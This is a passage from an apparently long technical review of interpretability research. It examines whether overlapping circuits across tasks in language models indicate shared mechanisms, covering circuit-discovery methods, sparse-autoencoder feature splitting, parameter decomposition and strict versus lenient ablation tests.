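Researchers also need a ceiling, because two searches for the same task's circuit seldom find exactly the same parts. They can estimate it by splitting one task's examples in half, finding a circuit from each half, and measuring the overlap. An overlap of 0.54 between two tasks is close to the most we could expect if the halves overlap by 0.60, but it means the tasks' circuits differ if the halves overlap by 0.95. On a scale from chance to ceiling, 0.54 is 89 percent of the way up in the first case and 54 percent in the second.

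An overlap between two tasks' circuits should hold under a second method of finding circuits. One method may remove connections one by one while another ranks them by attribution score, and the two can select quite different parts of the model. If the overlap is large under one method but not the other, it may come from the method rather than the model.

### Two working circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 Small that perform the same task but share as few connections as possible. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit had to work with every connection outside it set to zero.

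In the name task, both circuits favoured the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. They shared 96, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46, an overlap of 1.9 percent. Across nine tasks, many of them closely related grammar tests, the overlap ranged from 4.1 to 11.0 percent, and every circuit was at least 91 percent accurate.

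The same pairs of circuits overlapped by 49 to 93 percent when Chen and colleagues counted components. These figures look high mainly because each circuit contained 51 to 89 percent of the model's components. In the name task, the component overlap was 64 percent, but chance alone would give about 54 percent.

The 4.1 percent figure also makes ordinary searches look less stable than they are, because the penalty was meant to reduce overlap. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random starting point, pairs of circuits for the same task overlapped by 18.5 to 26.4 percent, which is still very low. If two circuits for the same task share only a fifth of their connections, an overlap of a fifth between circuits for different tasks can't show that the tasks use different mechanisms.

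Chen and colleagues also compared 20 circuits for the name task, found with the penalty, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. They take this as evidence against a common core, but the criterion is very strict. A connection that appeared in 90 percent of searches would have only a 12 percent chance of appearing in all 20. If the circuits overlapped only by chance, we would expect fewer than one connection to appear in all 20.

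The removal test suggests that the model does not have two separate mechanisms for the name task. Removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing between two names. The second circuit did not act as an independent backup, even though 1,193 of its 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or other connections interfere once the first circuit is gone. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would spoil the task, which may have contributed to the drop.

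### How a circuit can work without matching the model

The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found for the name task has three connections and is 86.7 percent accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. McDougall and colleagues identified the same head as a copy-suppression head.

The circuit gives this head input to copy or suppress but none that determines where it attends, so the head presumably spreads its attention evenly over the text. The wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so a head that suppresses everything it attends to would lower the wrong name's probability more, leaving the right name more likely. If the circuit works this way, it gets the answer without the induction and inhibition heads that contribute to the full model's answer.

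The accuracy test is easy to pass in this way because a circuit only has to make the right name more probable than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues ran another search method with two different goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34 percent when they had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They suggest that the stricter goal makes the search keep connections unrelated to the task. The stricter goal might also rule out shortcuts that the full model doesn't rely on.

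There is a mathematical argument for why many circuits should work. The number of possible sets of 1,000 connections is astronomically large, but the number of noticeably different effects on the output is much smaller, so some very different sets must have nearly the same effect. The proof assumes that the effect of a set is roughly the sum of the effects of its connections, and that there are enough possible sets relative to the number of distinct effects. Since the argument is based on counting sets, it could apply equally to a model made of narrow skills and to one made of general mechanisms.

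### Variants of a task and mixtures of tasks

The choice of examples also affects which circuit a search finds. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several variants of four familiar tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small and two models with seven or eight billion weights. When they kept the top 5 percent of connections, the average overlaps between circuits for variants of the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, compared with about 0.03 expected by chance.

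In one task, a model had to identify what a box contained from a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". The variants differed in where that item appeared in the list. In the model Qwen2.5, the circuits for the fifth and sixth positions overlapped by 0.76, but those for the first and eighth by only 0.41. The circuit for the second position scored 111 percent for faithfulness on its own examples and 33 percent on those for the eighth. A score can exceed 100 percent because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

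Here the circuits differed in function as well as structure, so the model may well retrieve items from different parts of a list in different ways. A circuit found from one set of examples may therefore represent only part of what people would call a single task.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Rai and colleagues found separate circuits for addition and the box task, and each scored near zero on the other task. When they then searched for a single circuit using an equal mix of examples from both tasks, they found one that scored 90 percent on addition and 85 percent on the box task.

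That circuit's scores would not show that it combined two mechanisms. The same could happen within a single task if the model solves some examples one way and some another. The overlap between two tasks might then come from a mechanism that only a minority of the examples use.

### Different connections, same behaviour

Circuits may differ in structure without differing in function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a word-copying task on five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt listed a series of unrelated words and then repeated the first five, and the model had to supply the sixth. In each model, the researchers found circuits for four ranges of word frequency and for a mixture of them, using three separate samples for each, which gave 75 circuits in total.

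In the largest model, circuits for words in different frequency ranges overlapped almost as much as circuits for the same range found from different samples. The average overlap was 0.37 between ranges and 0.39 within a range, while chance would give about 0.01. The overlap between ranges was therefore about 95 percent of the way from chance to the overlap within a range, so the 0.37 is weak evidence that rare and common words need different mechanisms.

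The exclusive connections were not specialised either. They achieved nothing on their own, but adding them to the core shared by all five circuits raised the largest model's accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words for which the search had selected them and by 73 points on the others. This gives a transfer efficiency of 0.97.

The core alone recovered only 14 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in this model. Including every connection found in at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in all but the smallest model. A core limited to parts that appear in every circuit can therefore leave out much of a shared mechanism, because the search sometimes selects a substitute.

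One result looks more like specialisation. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. When they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

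They also checked that their methods could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that indicated which to follow. One rule required copying from the prompt, and the other required recalling a memorised answer. In six networks, removing attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, compared with 0.14 for random circuits of the same sizes. Parts exclusive to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06.

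This makes the word-frequency result more convincing, but only for mechanisms at the level of connections between components. The researchers did not test whether the same components use different features for rare and common words.

### What an overlap can establish

No fixed level of overlap distinguishes one shared mechanism from two separate ones. Circuits for two distinct rules overlapped by 0.21 in the small transformers, while circuits for a single task in GPT-2 Small can overlap by only 0.04. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. The case for separate mechanisms is much stronger if the overlap is also far below the ceiling, each circuit fails on the other task, and the parts exclusive to each circuit help only with that circuit's task.

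High overlap doesn't prove that a mechanism is shared either. Across the 136 pairs of task variants that Rai and colleagues compared, overlap was a poor guide to which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for the 43 pairs in which each variant's circuit worked on the other variant, 0.55 for the 86 pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for the seven pairs in which neither did.

Even successful transfer does not show whether the common parts do the same thing in both tasks. Determining that requires intervening on what those parts do, as Merullo and colleagues did on the colour task.

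## Does overlap show a shared mechanism?

Suppose a model's circuits for continuing a numbered list and for naming the country of a capital share many components. This overlap has at least three possible explanations. The shared components could be a reusable core that performs the same operation in both tasks, such as fetching an item from earlier in the text. They could hold a separate mechanism for each task in superposition, so that the two tasks use the same components for different operations. Or they could do basic processing that every input needs, such as turning each word into a form that later layers can use.

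These explanations make different predictions. If the components are a reusable core, changing what they do in one task should have a predictable effect in the other. A model that shares more between two versions of a task should also do better on the less familiar version. If the components hold separate mechanisms in superposition, the overlap should shrink when researchers count neurons or features, and removing the right neurons should harm one task but not the other. If the components are infrastructure, they should appear in the circuits of tasks with nothing in common, and removing them should harm every task. More than one explanation can be true of the same model, or even the same component.

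### Six tasks at two levels of detail

Li and Subramani discuss all three explanations, and their experiments are the most direct attempt to test what overlap means. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, and three multiple-choice tasks. One of these asks for the colour of an object in a passage, and the other two, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, consist of school science questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

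For each task and model, they found a circuit as follows:

1. Take 1,000 prompts and pair each with an altered version that has a different correct answer.
2. Compute an attribution score for every part of the model on each pair, and keep the top 10 percent. These parts are the circuit for that example.
3. Keep the parts that appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. These form the task's circuit.
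4. Set the outputs of those parts to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts.

They did this once with components and once with MLP neurons, and computed the scores with two methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the altered prompt and the original. RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal computed under modified rules, which are meant to approximate real patching more closely.

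They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the specificity gap, averaged over the other five tasks. They also compared each removal with the removal of random parts.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
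| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Extra damage over random removal (share of normal accuracy) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |

Within a task, the same components recur from example to example, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. When circuits are made of neurons, removing the task's own circuit does far more harm than removing another task's, but hardly any of the neurons in one example's circuit recur in half of the examples. Li and Subramani found the same contrast when they replaced the removed parts' outputs with averages instead of zeros.

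We would expect roughly this if each component held many separate mechanisms in superposition. But some of the contrast comes from how many components the researchers removed and which kinds they counted.

### Circuits made mostly of MLP blocks

Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. Its EAP-IG circuits have about 24 components each, and 93.5 percent of these are MLP blocks. Each circuit therefore contains about 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits are almost certain to overlap heavily. Two random sets of 22 MLP blocks would share about 19, and pairs of circuits in this model shared 19 to 21 components on average.

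This also weakens the evidence that the circuits are not specific. A model that has lost 22 of its 26 MLP blocks may be unable to answer anything, whichever task's circuit the researchers removed. The random control doesn't solve this problem, because Li and Subramani meant it to contain as many blocks as the circuit but drew it from outside the circuit, where only four blocks remain.

In the Llama and Qwen models, half to three quarters of each EAP-IG circuit consists of attention heads, and two tasks' circuits share 45 to 49 percent of their combined parts. Circuits for related tasks tend to overlap more. Across the five models, the circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped by 0.76 to 0.96. Under RelP, the circuits for the colour questions also overlapped with those for the science questions, by 0.46 to 0.86.

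A shared operation could explain that last result, since the model has to turn its choice into a letter in all three multiple-choice tasks. The altered prompts for these tasks list the same answers in a different order, so the attribution scores are probably higher for parts that track the correct letter than for parts that supply the scientific knowledge.

RelP's specificity gap averaged 5.4 points across five models, but it was 13 to 14 points in the two Gemma models and about zero in the other three. In those three, removing a task's circuit did only 7 to 21 percent more damage than removing random parts, so the near-zero gap is weak evidence that the tasks share anything important.

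The two methods also identify different components as important. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. EAP-IG's circuit for addition therefore tends to resemble its circuit for science questions more than it resembles RelP's circuit for addition. Some of the overlap between tasks must come from the kinds of components each method tends to select.

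Li and Subramani also separated each pair of circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the core reduced performance the most on every task except addition. On the other five tasks, removing a task's exclusive parts reduced performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The researchers suspect that these parts are either noise or relevant but insufficient on their own.

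When the parts exclusive to addition were removed, the models lost 95 percent of their accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. This is a clear case of specialised components. The explanation may simply be that addition depends on several MLP blocks that the other tasks don't need. EAP-IG's addition circuits in the Llama models contain all 28 MLP blocks, while the circuits for other tasks leave some out.

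### The parts common to all six tasks

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads. Each task's circuit contains roughly 30 to 45 of the model's 672 heads, and six random selections of that size would almost never all share even one head.

Li and Subramani recorded where the three heads attend at the end of 16 prompts from each task:

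- A head in layer 4 places 76 percent of its attention on the marker at the start of the text and only 10 percent on the body of the prompt.
- A head in layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer letters more than about 90 percent of the model's heads do.
- A head in layer 15 places 74 percent of its attention on the body of the prompt. It places 34 percent on the digits in addition, 47 percent on "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47 percent on the names in indirect object identification.

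The layer-4 head looks like infrastructure, since it behaves in much the same way whatever the prompt contains. The layer-15 head is a better candidate for a reusable operation because it finds different material in each task, depending on what the model needs for its answer. But attention shows only where a head takes information from. The researchers did not change what any of these heads did, so we don't know whether the layer-15 head passes on digits and names in the same way, or whether later parts of the model use them similarly.

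The 14 MLP blocks make up most of this core, and Li and Subramani leave them for future work. They suggest that such blocks may store knowledge, put tokens into a useful form or adjust positional information. If so, the blocks would be infrastructure, although they can also hold specialised mechanisms.

### What the neuron circuits leave out

The neuron circuits contain no attention heads, because Li and Subramani divided only the MLP blocks into neurons. The circuits therefore cannot include induction heads, mover heads or the other general mechanisms that researchers have studied most closely. The neuron results can show that MLP blocks contain specialised parts, but not that the whole model consists of such parts.

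In indirect object identification, for example, removing the task's neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy, which makes sense if attention heads mainly perform the task. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, removing the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent. But removing each example's own highest-scoring features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the wording of the template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

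A general mechanism could produce the low consistency of neurons and features as easily as a collection of narrow ones could. A model needs different features to represent "Ingrid" and "Tomas", even if the same heads copy both names in the same way. Neurons and features will therefore look inconsistent whenever they represent what an operation works on.

The features were not as consistent and specific as we might expect a more natural unit to be. Their average reuse was 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons and at least 91 percent for components in the same model. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 4 percent for neurons and 41 percent for features. The specificity gap was 28.3 percent of normal accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. However, feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits.

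Autoencoders with four times as many features did not improve consistency in the three tasks that Li and Subramani tested. But the autoencoders left up to 53 percent of the variation in a layer's activations unexplained. The researchers kept this unexplained part intact when they removed features, so they would not have removed any shared operation it contained.

The low overlap between neuron circuits partly reflects their different sizes. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit for ARC Challenge has about 173 neurons and its circuit for the colour questions has nearly 6,900, so their Jaccard overlap could be at most 0.025.

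Tasks share neurons much less extensively than they share components, but still far more than expected by chance. On average, the circuits for the other five tasks each contain 63 of the 173 neurons in the ARC Challenge circuit, compared with about two expected by chance. The ARC Easy circuit accounts for much of this overlap, but even if it contained all 173, the other four circuits would still contain about 35 of them on average. Some of these shared neurons may serve the multiple-choice format.

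### Reuse during pretraining

If models relied at first on a few general mechanisms and added narrow ones later, each example's circuit might contain more parts that other examples don't use as training progresses. Li and Subramani took ten training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about four trillion tokens, and measured how much of each example's component circuit recurred in at least 95 percent of a task's examples.

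Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19 to 26 percent for indirect objects, 7 to 19 percent for addition, and 0 to 15 percent for the other tasks.

The decline is weak evidence that the model gradually adds narrow skills. Reuse is measured across examples of one task, so it could fall even if different tasks came to share more of their circuits. For most of training, the model performed no better than chance on addition and the multiple-choice questions. Its early circuits for those tasks may be consistent only because the model processed every prompt in the same crude way.

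The final stage of training, on a smaller set of curated text, makes the results even harder to interpret. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38 to 98 percent, and reuse on that task rose to between 30 and 33 percent, but reuse for indirect objects fell to 7 percent. A model can evidently become much better at a task while its circuit for that task becomes more consistent.

### Arithmetic in different notations

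MLP blocks hold separate mechanisms in some cases. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that in simple sums, distinct sets of MLP neurons, spread over several blocks, produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer in parallel and independently. Counting only blocks would make these narrower mechanisms look like a single mechanism for addition.

Each of these narrow mechanisms could still work in many contexts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons that matter for the same operations in symbols, computer code and word problems. The highest-ranked neurons formed a small core shared by all three formats. The overlap fell as the researchers included lower-ranked neurons, so those neurons were more specific to one format. This held for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This is evidence that overlap can remain when researchers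 look inside the blocks.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests whether such sharing is associated with better performance, as it should be if models have a reusable core. For each of 13 models, the researchers compared the circuit for arithmetic in numerals with the circuits for arithmetic in English, Spanish and Italian, keeping the top 1 percent of units in each circuit.

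| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.005. Models whose English circuit resembled their numeral circuit more closely tended to be more accurate in English, and the same was true in Spanish. The correlation for Italian was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the three correlations are too uncertain to show that Italian differs from the other two languages, and most models did so badly in Italian that there was little success to predict.

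These correlations have two plausible explanations besides a reusable core. Another factor, such as more training text in the language, might raise both accuracy and overlap. Or higher accuracy might itself increase the overlap, since a circuit traced on problems that a model cannot solve may consist largely of parts that produce wrong answers. A more direct test would be to insert activations from a numeral problem into the same problem in English and check whether the answer improves.

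### Arithmetic and grammar

If overlap comes mostly from infrastructure, it should extend to tasks as different as arithmetic and grammar. Kisako and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models, using EAP-IG to select the top 2.5 percent of connections as each task's circuit. They then ran each task on the other tasks' circuits. The table shows some results for Qwen3-8B. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer.

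| Circuit used | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Verb agreement | Pronouns | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums written in numerals and for sums written in words are almost interchangeable, though the prompts share few tokens. Neither circuit has any appreciable effect on the three language tasks, which are choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she", and completing phrases like "roses, and other". Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language are largely separate in the models.

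The separation is less clean in the other direction, since the three language circuits achieve 38 to 48 percent of the arithmetic circuit's score on sums in numerals. The Llama model and the other two Qwen models show a similar imbalance, but in Gemma 2 2B the language circuits do little for arithmetic. Some connections in the language circuits may belong to infrastructure that arithmetic also needs. The researchers do not report how well random circuits of the same size would do, so this partial success is hard to interpret.

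The language tasks don't share much with one another either. The circuit for categories scores only 0.07 on verb agreement and 0.08 on pronouns. This looks more like separate circuits for most abilities, with substantial sharing between some of them, than like a boundary between arithmetic and language.

The required operation seems to matter more than the input. One task asks the model to write out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words, without calculating it. The circuit for sums in numerals scored only 0.40 on this task even though the expressions were the same, while the task's own circuit scored 0.98. Finding the term to calculate first in an expression and finding the head word of the innermost phrase in a sentence are superficially similar, since both require the model to work out a structure, but the circuit for each scored below 0.2 on the other.

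Li and Subramani also used EAP-IG but found heavy overlap between unrelated tasks. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Li and Subramani selected components and tested what happened without them, while Kisako and colleagues selected connections and tested what a circuit could do on its own. The same components could be necessary for arithmetic and grammar while different connections between them determine the answer. Kisako and colleagues also warn that low overlap does not imply independence, since a few shared connections might contribute heavily to several tasks.

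### Circuits for judging text

Developers often use language models to grade text, but the grades can depend on how the question is asked. A model may give two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answer "No" when asked whether they are similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in five models with 7 to 27 billion weights. The tasks included judging grammar, sentence similarity, online reviews and answer quality.

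In Gemma-3-12B, 200-connection circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. To check that this did not come from noisy searches, Feldhus and colleagues also compared circuits from two halves of the same task's examples. These overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks. The overlap in connections between halves was 22.4 percent for reviews and 25.6 percent for the quality of answers, compared with at most 6.8 percent for random circuits.

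The split-half control shows that the searches find something real but are imprecise. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 25 percent share only 40 percent of their connections. If the circuit for a single task varies this much, a similar overlap between two tasks cannot rule out modest differences between their mechanisms.

Feldhus and colleagues then looked for components that a model needs to make a judgment, whatever the answer format. On the same examples, they traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for labels such as "Yes" and "No". The shared part, which they call the Latent Evaluator, consisted of two to ten components per model, mostly MLP blocks.

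Removing the shared connections step by step destroyed the models' judgments. If the models needed the shared components for all tasks, removing them should also have ruined the models' knowledge of other subjects. In most of the models, however, removing them damaged this knowledge less than removing an equal number of random heads and blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, removing the shared components lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78 to 48 percent, while random removal lowered it to 20 percent. Gemma-3-12B was an exception. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 18 percent without the shared components, but only to 56 percent after random removal.

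That comparison is weaker evidence against infrastructure than it appears, because the shared components lie mostly in the middle and later layers, while the random sets could include early blocks that almost every task needs. In Qwen2.5-14B, the results of removing two random blocks had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across three trials. A control that removed blocks from similar layers would be more informative.

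The researchers also tested the idea of a reusable core directly. They recorded the activity of the shared components while a model rated a text 5, then inserted that activity into the model's run on a prompt that asked for a label and normally got a negative answer. If the components represent the judgment the same way in both formats, the answer should become positive.

In Qwen2.5-7B, this worked on at least 99 percent of examples in four tasks and 66 percent in the fifth. In the other four models, it changed more than half of the answers in only two of 19 model-task pairs. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the later parts that turn a judgment into a label, which may not pass on the inserted signal when several labels compete. They acknowledge that the shared components might instead represent the judgment differently in each format, but they think this is less likely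 because changing activity along a single direction still shifted the models' ratings.

Qwen2.5-7B also had the highest overlap of connections between tasks. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B used largely the same components across tasks, but the connections overlapped less, and the transfer failed in most tasks in both models. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but in these two, high component overlap was a poor predictor of whether activity from one format would work in another.

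## What should count as one mechanism?

Li and Subramani got opposite impressions of the same models from counting components and from counting neurons. A model's weights don't mark where one mechanism stops and the next begins, so researchers have to choose a unit. Their choice can make a model look like a long list of narrow skills or a short list of general ones. Sparse autoencoders produce the longest lists.

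### Larger dictionaries and rarer concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They then looked for features that represented a single chemical element. Elements that appear often in the training text nearly always had such a feature, while those that rarely appear did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer elements.

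The same was true of cities, animals and foods. In each category, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in use. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion features to have the same chance. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all.

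We would expect this under the quantization model, since a closer look at a long tail should keep revealing rarer items. But a sparse autoencoder would probably add features in order of frequency whether or not the language model had learned them as separate items. Its training lowers the average error over all tokens, and a feature for a common element lowers the error on more of them.

### How one feature becomes many

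Larger dictionaries also divide up features that smaller ones contain, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

An autoencoder can learn narrow entries even when the model itself uses general features. Suppose a model represents places with 20 features for regions, such as the Pacific, and 10 for types, such as capitals. It represents Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau, with two active features, "Pacific" and "capital". An autoencoder with 30 entries could give each feature its own entry. One with 200 entries could instead give each combination its own entry, such as "Pacific capital", and would then need only one active entry per place. Training penalises active entries but not the total number of entries, so it favours the 200 narrow ones.

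Those entries would also have a longer tail of rarely active features than the 30 they replaced. Suppose the most common region accounts for 1 in 5 place names and the rarest for 1 in 200, while the types range from 1 in 3 to 1 in 100. If region and type are independent, the combinations range from 1 in 15 to 1 in 20,000. Someone who studied only the larger dictionary would see many specialised features, most of them rarely active, even though the model had 30 reusable ones.

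Some of the features added in a larger dictionary are fragments of old ones, but others are not. Templeton and colleagues also found earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Both kinds make the list of features longer, so its length is poor evidence of how many separate things the model has learned.

### Where to break a line

A single behaviour can raise the same problem. Plain text often has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model has to predict where each line will end. Michaud and colleagues' gradient clustering put such predictions into one cluster, which made them look like one narrow skill. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes them:

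1. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, which gives the number of characters in the current line.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much space is left.
3. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the likely next word, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

The model represents the character count as a position along a curve in its activations. The curve winds through about six dimensions, so that nearby counts have similar representations and distant counts do not. A sparse autoencoder represents this curve with about ten features, each active over a different range of counts.

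This seems better counted as one mechanism than as ten. The character count varies smoothly along the curve, and a larger dictionary could presumably cut the same curve into 20 ranges without any change in the model. But even one may be too simple. The character count could be useful elsewhere, for instance in lining up the columns of a table. If the model used it there too, counting characters would be a shared mechanism, and breaking lines would be one of the things the model builds from it. We can't tell whether it does by studying line breaks alone.

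### Dividing up the weights

Features describe activations, which are the results of a model's computations. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights that perform the computations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The work comes mainly from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Leaving out the embedding tables, the researchers divided the model's other 24 weight matrices as follows:

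1. Write each matrix as a sum of many rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece responds to one direction in its input and adds one fixed vector to the output, scaled by the strength of the response. A leftover matrix makes the sum exact.
2. Train a second network to estimate the causal importance of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that removing all or part of the piece should not change the model's prediction.
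3. Test these estimates by weakening the pieces. Multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1, so that a piece with importance 1 stays intact and a piece with importance 0 can have any strength. Choose some sets of numbers at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that changes the predictions most.
4. Adjust the pieces and the second network to keep these changes small while making as few pieces important as possible. An extra penalty discourages pieces that are important very often.

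The adversarial ablation in step 3 discourages splitting one general mechanism into many narrow ones. Suppose a model has one general piece that copies names, and a decomposition replaces it with a separate piece for each name. When the name is "Ingrid", only the "Ingrid" piece counts as important. If the researchers always removed all the other pieces together, the model would still work and the decomposition would pass the test. But the adversarial search can leave the other pieces on. Because they all lie within the same general mechanism, many of them also respond to "Ingrid", and their combined output is too large and points in the wrong direction.

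The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, 205 of those used (2.1 percent) were important at each token. For comparison, the model has 28 components and 12,288 MLP neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues then varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original. The number in use, counted here as those active at least once in every million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. They also trained transcoders on the model. These networks, also used in Lindsey and colleagues' study, imitate MLP blocks using sparse features. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and the researchers confirmed that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

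A count that stays the same when there is room for more pieces is an improvement over counting features, but it still depends on other choices. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, if the penalty on frequent use is too low, the method tends to produce fewer pieces, each doing several unrelated things. The restriction to rank-one pieces also affects the count, because a mechanism that needs two directions has to appear as at least two pieces.

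*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists six pieces in a single matrix with almost the same description, predicting the rest of an emoticon after a character such as a colon. They could be six mechanisms or one mechanism that needs six directions. The researchers' method for grouping pieces that are important together only compares importance at the same token. They note that the query and key pieces of an induction head might never be important at the same token. The method could therefore fail to group the pieces of the best-known general mechanism.

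### One computation in several heads

Parameter decomposition also shows why attention heads can be a poor unit for counting mechanisms. In the model's second layer, one head places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so most researchers would call it a previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces much of this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, which are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens respectively. Together they increase attention to nearby tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. The heads seem to extract mostly different information from those tokens, though the evidence for this is weak. If so, the layer has one mechanism for attending to nearby tokens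 and several for extracting information from them.

The same query piece also combines with a second key piece, which is important on 16 percent of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This combination makes most of the heads attend to an earlier boundary, at a distance that varies by head. Counting each head as one mechanism would therefore count one computation several times and overlook that the previous-token head does at least two things.

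### A strict test and a lenient one

How researchers test a circuit can affect how much sharing they find as much as their choice of unit does. In one study, a model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with probability 0.586 and "his" after "The prince lost" with probability 0.512. The researchers used two tests to find the pieces behind each prediction. The lenient test removes all the other pieces together, as most circuit studies do, and the strict test adds random and adversarial ablation.

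| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces for "her" | 150 | 6 |
| Pieces for "his" | 160 | 6 |
| Pieces shared at the same position | 95 | 0 |

The two prompts use entirely separate mechanisms by the lenient test, but by the strict one, nearly two thirds of the pieces in the "her" circuit are also in the "his" circuit. These include a path that starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The path that carries femaleness from "princess" to the next token is, as expected, missing from the "his" circuit.

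On their own, the six pieces for "her" raise its probability to 0.895, well above the full model's. But an adversarial choice of the supposedly unimportant pieces lowers it to less than 0.0005, so the model's normal computation must depend on much more than those six. The researchers suspect that the same problem affects much of the literature on circuits. If so, some of the low overlaps between circuits for similar tasks may come from lenient tests that omit the shared parts.

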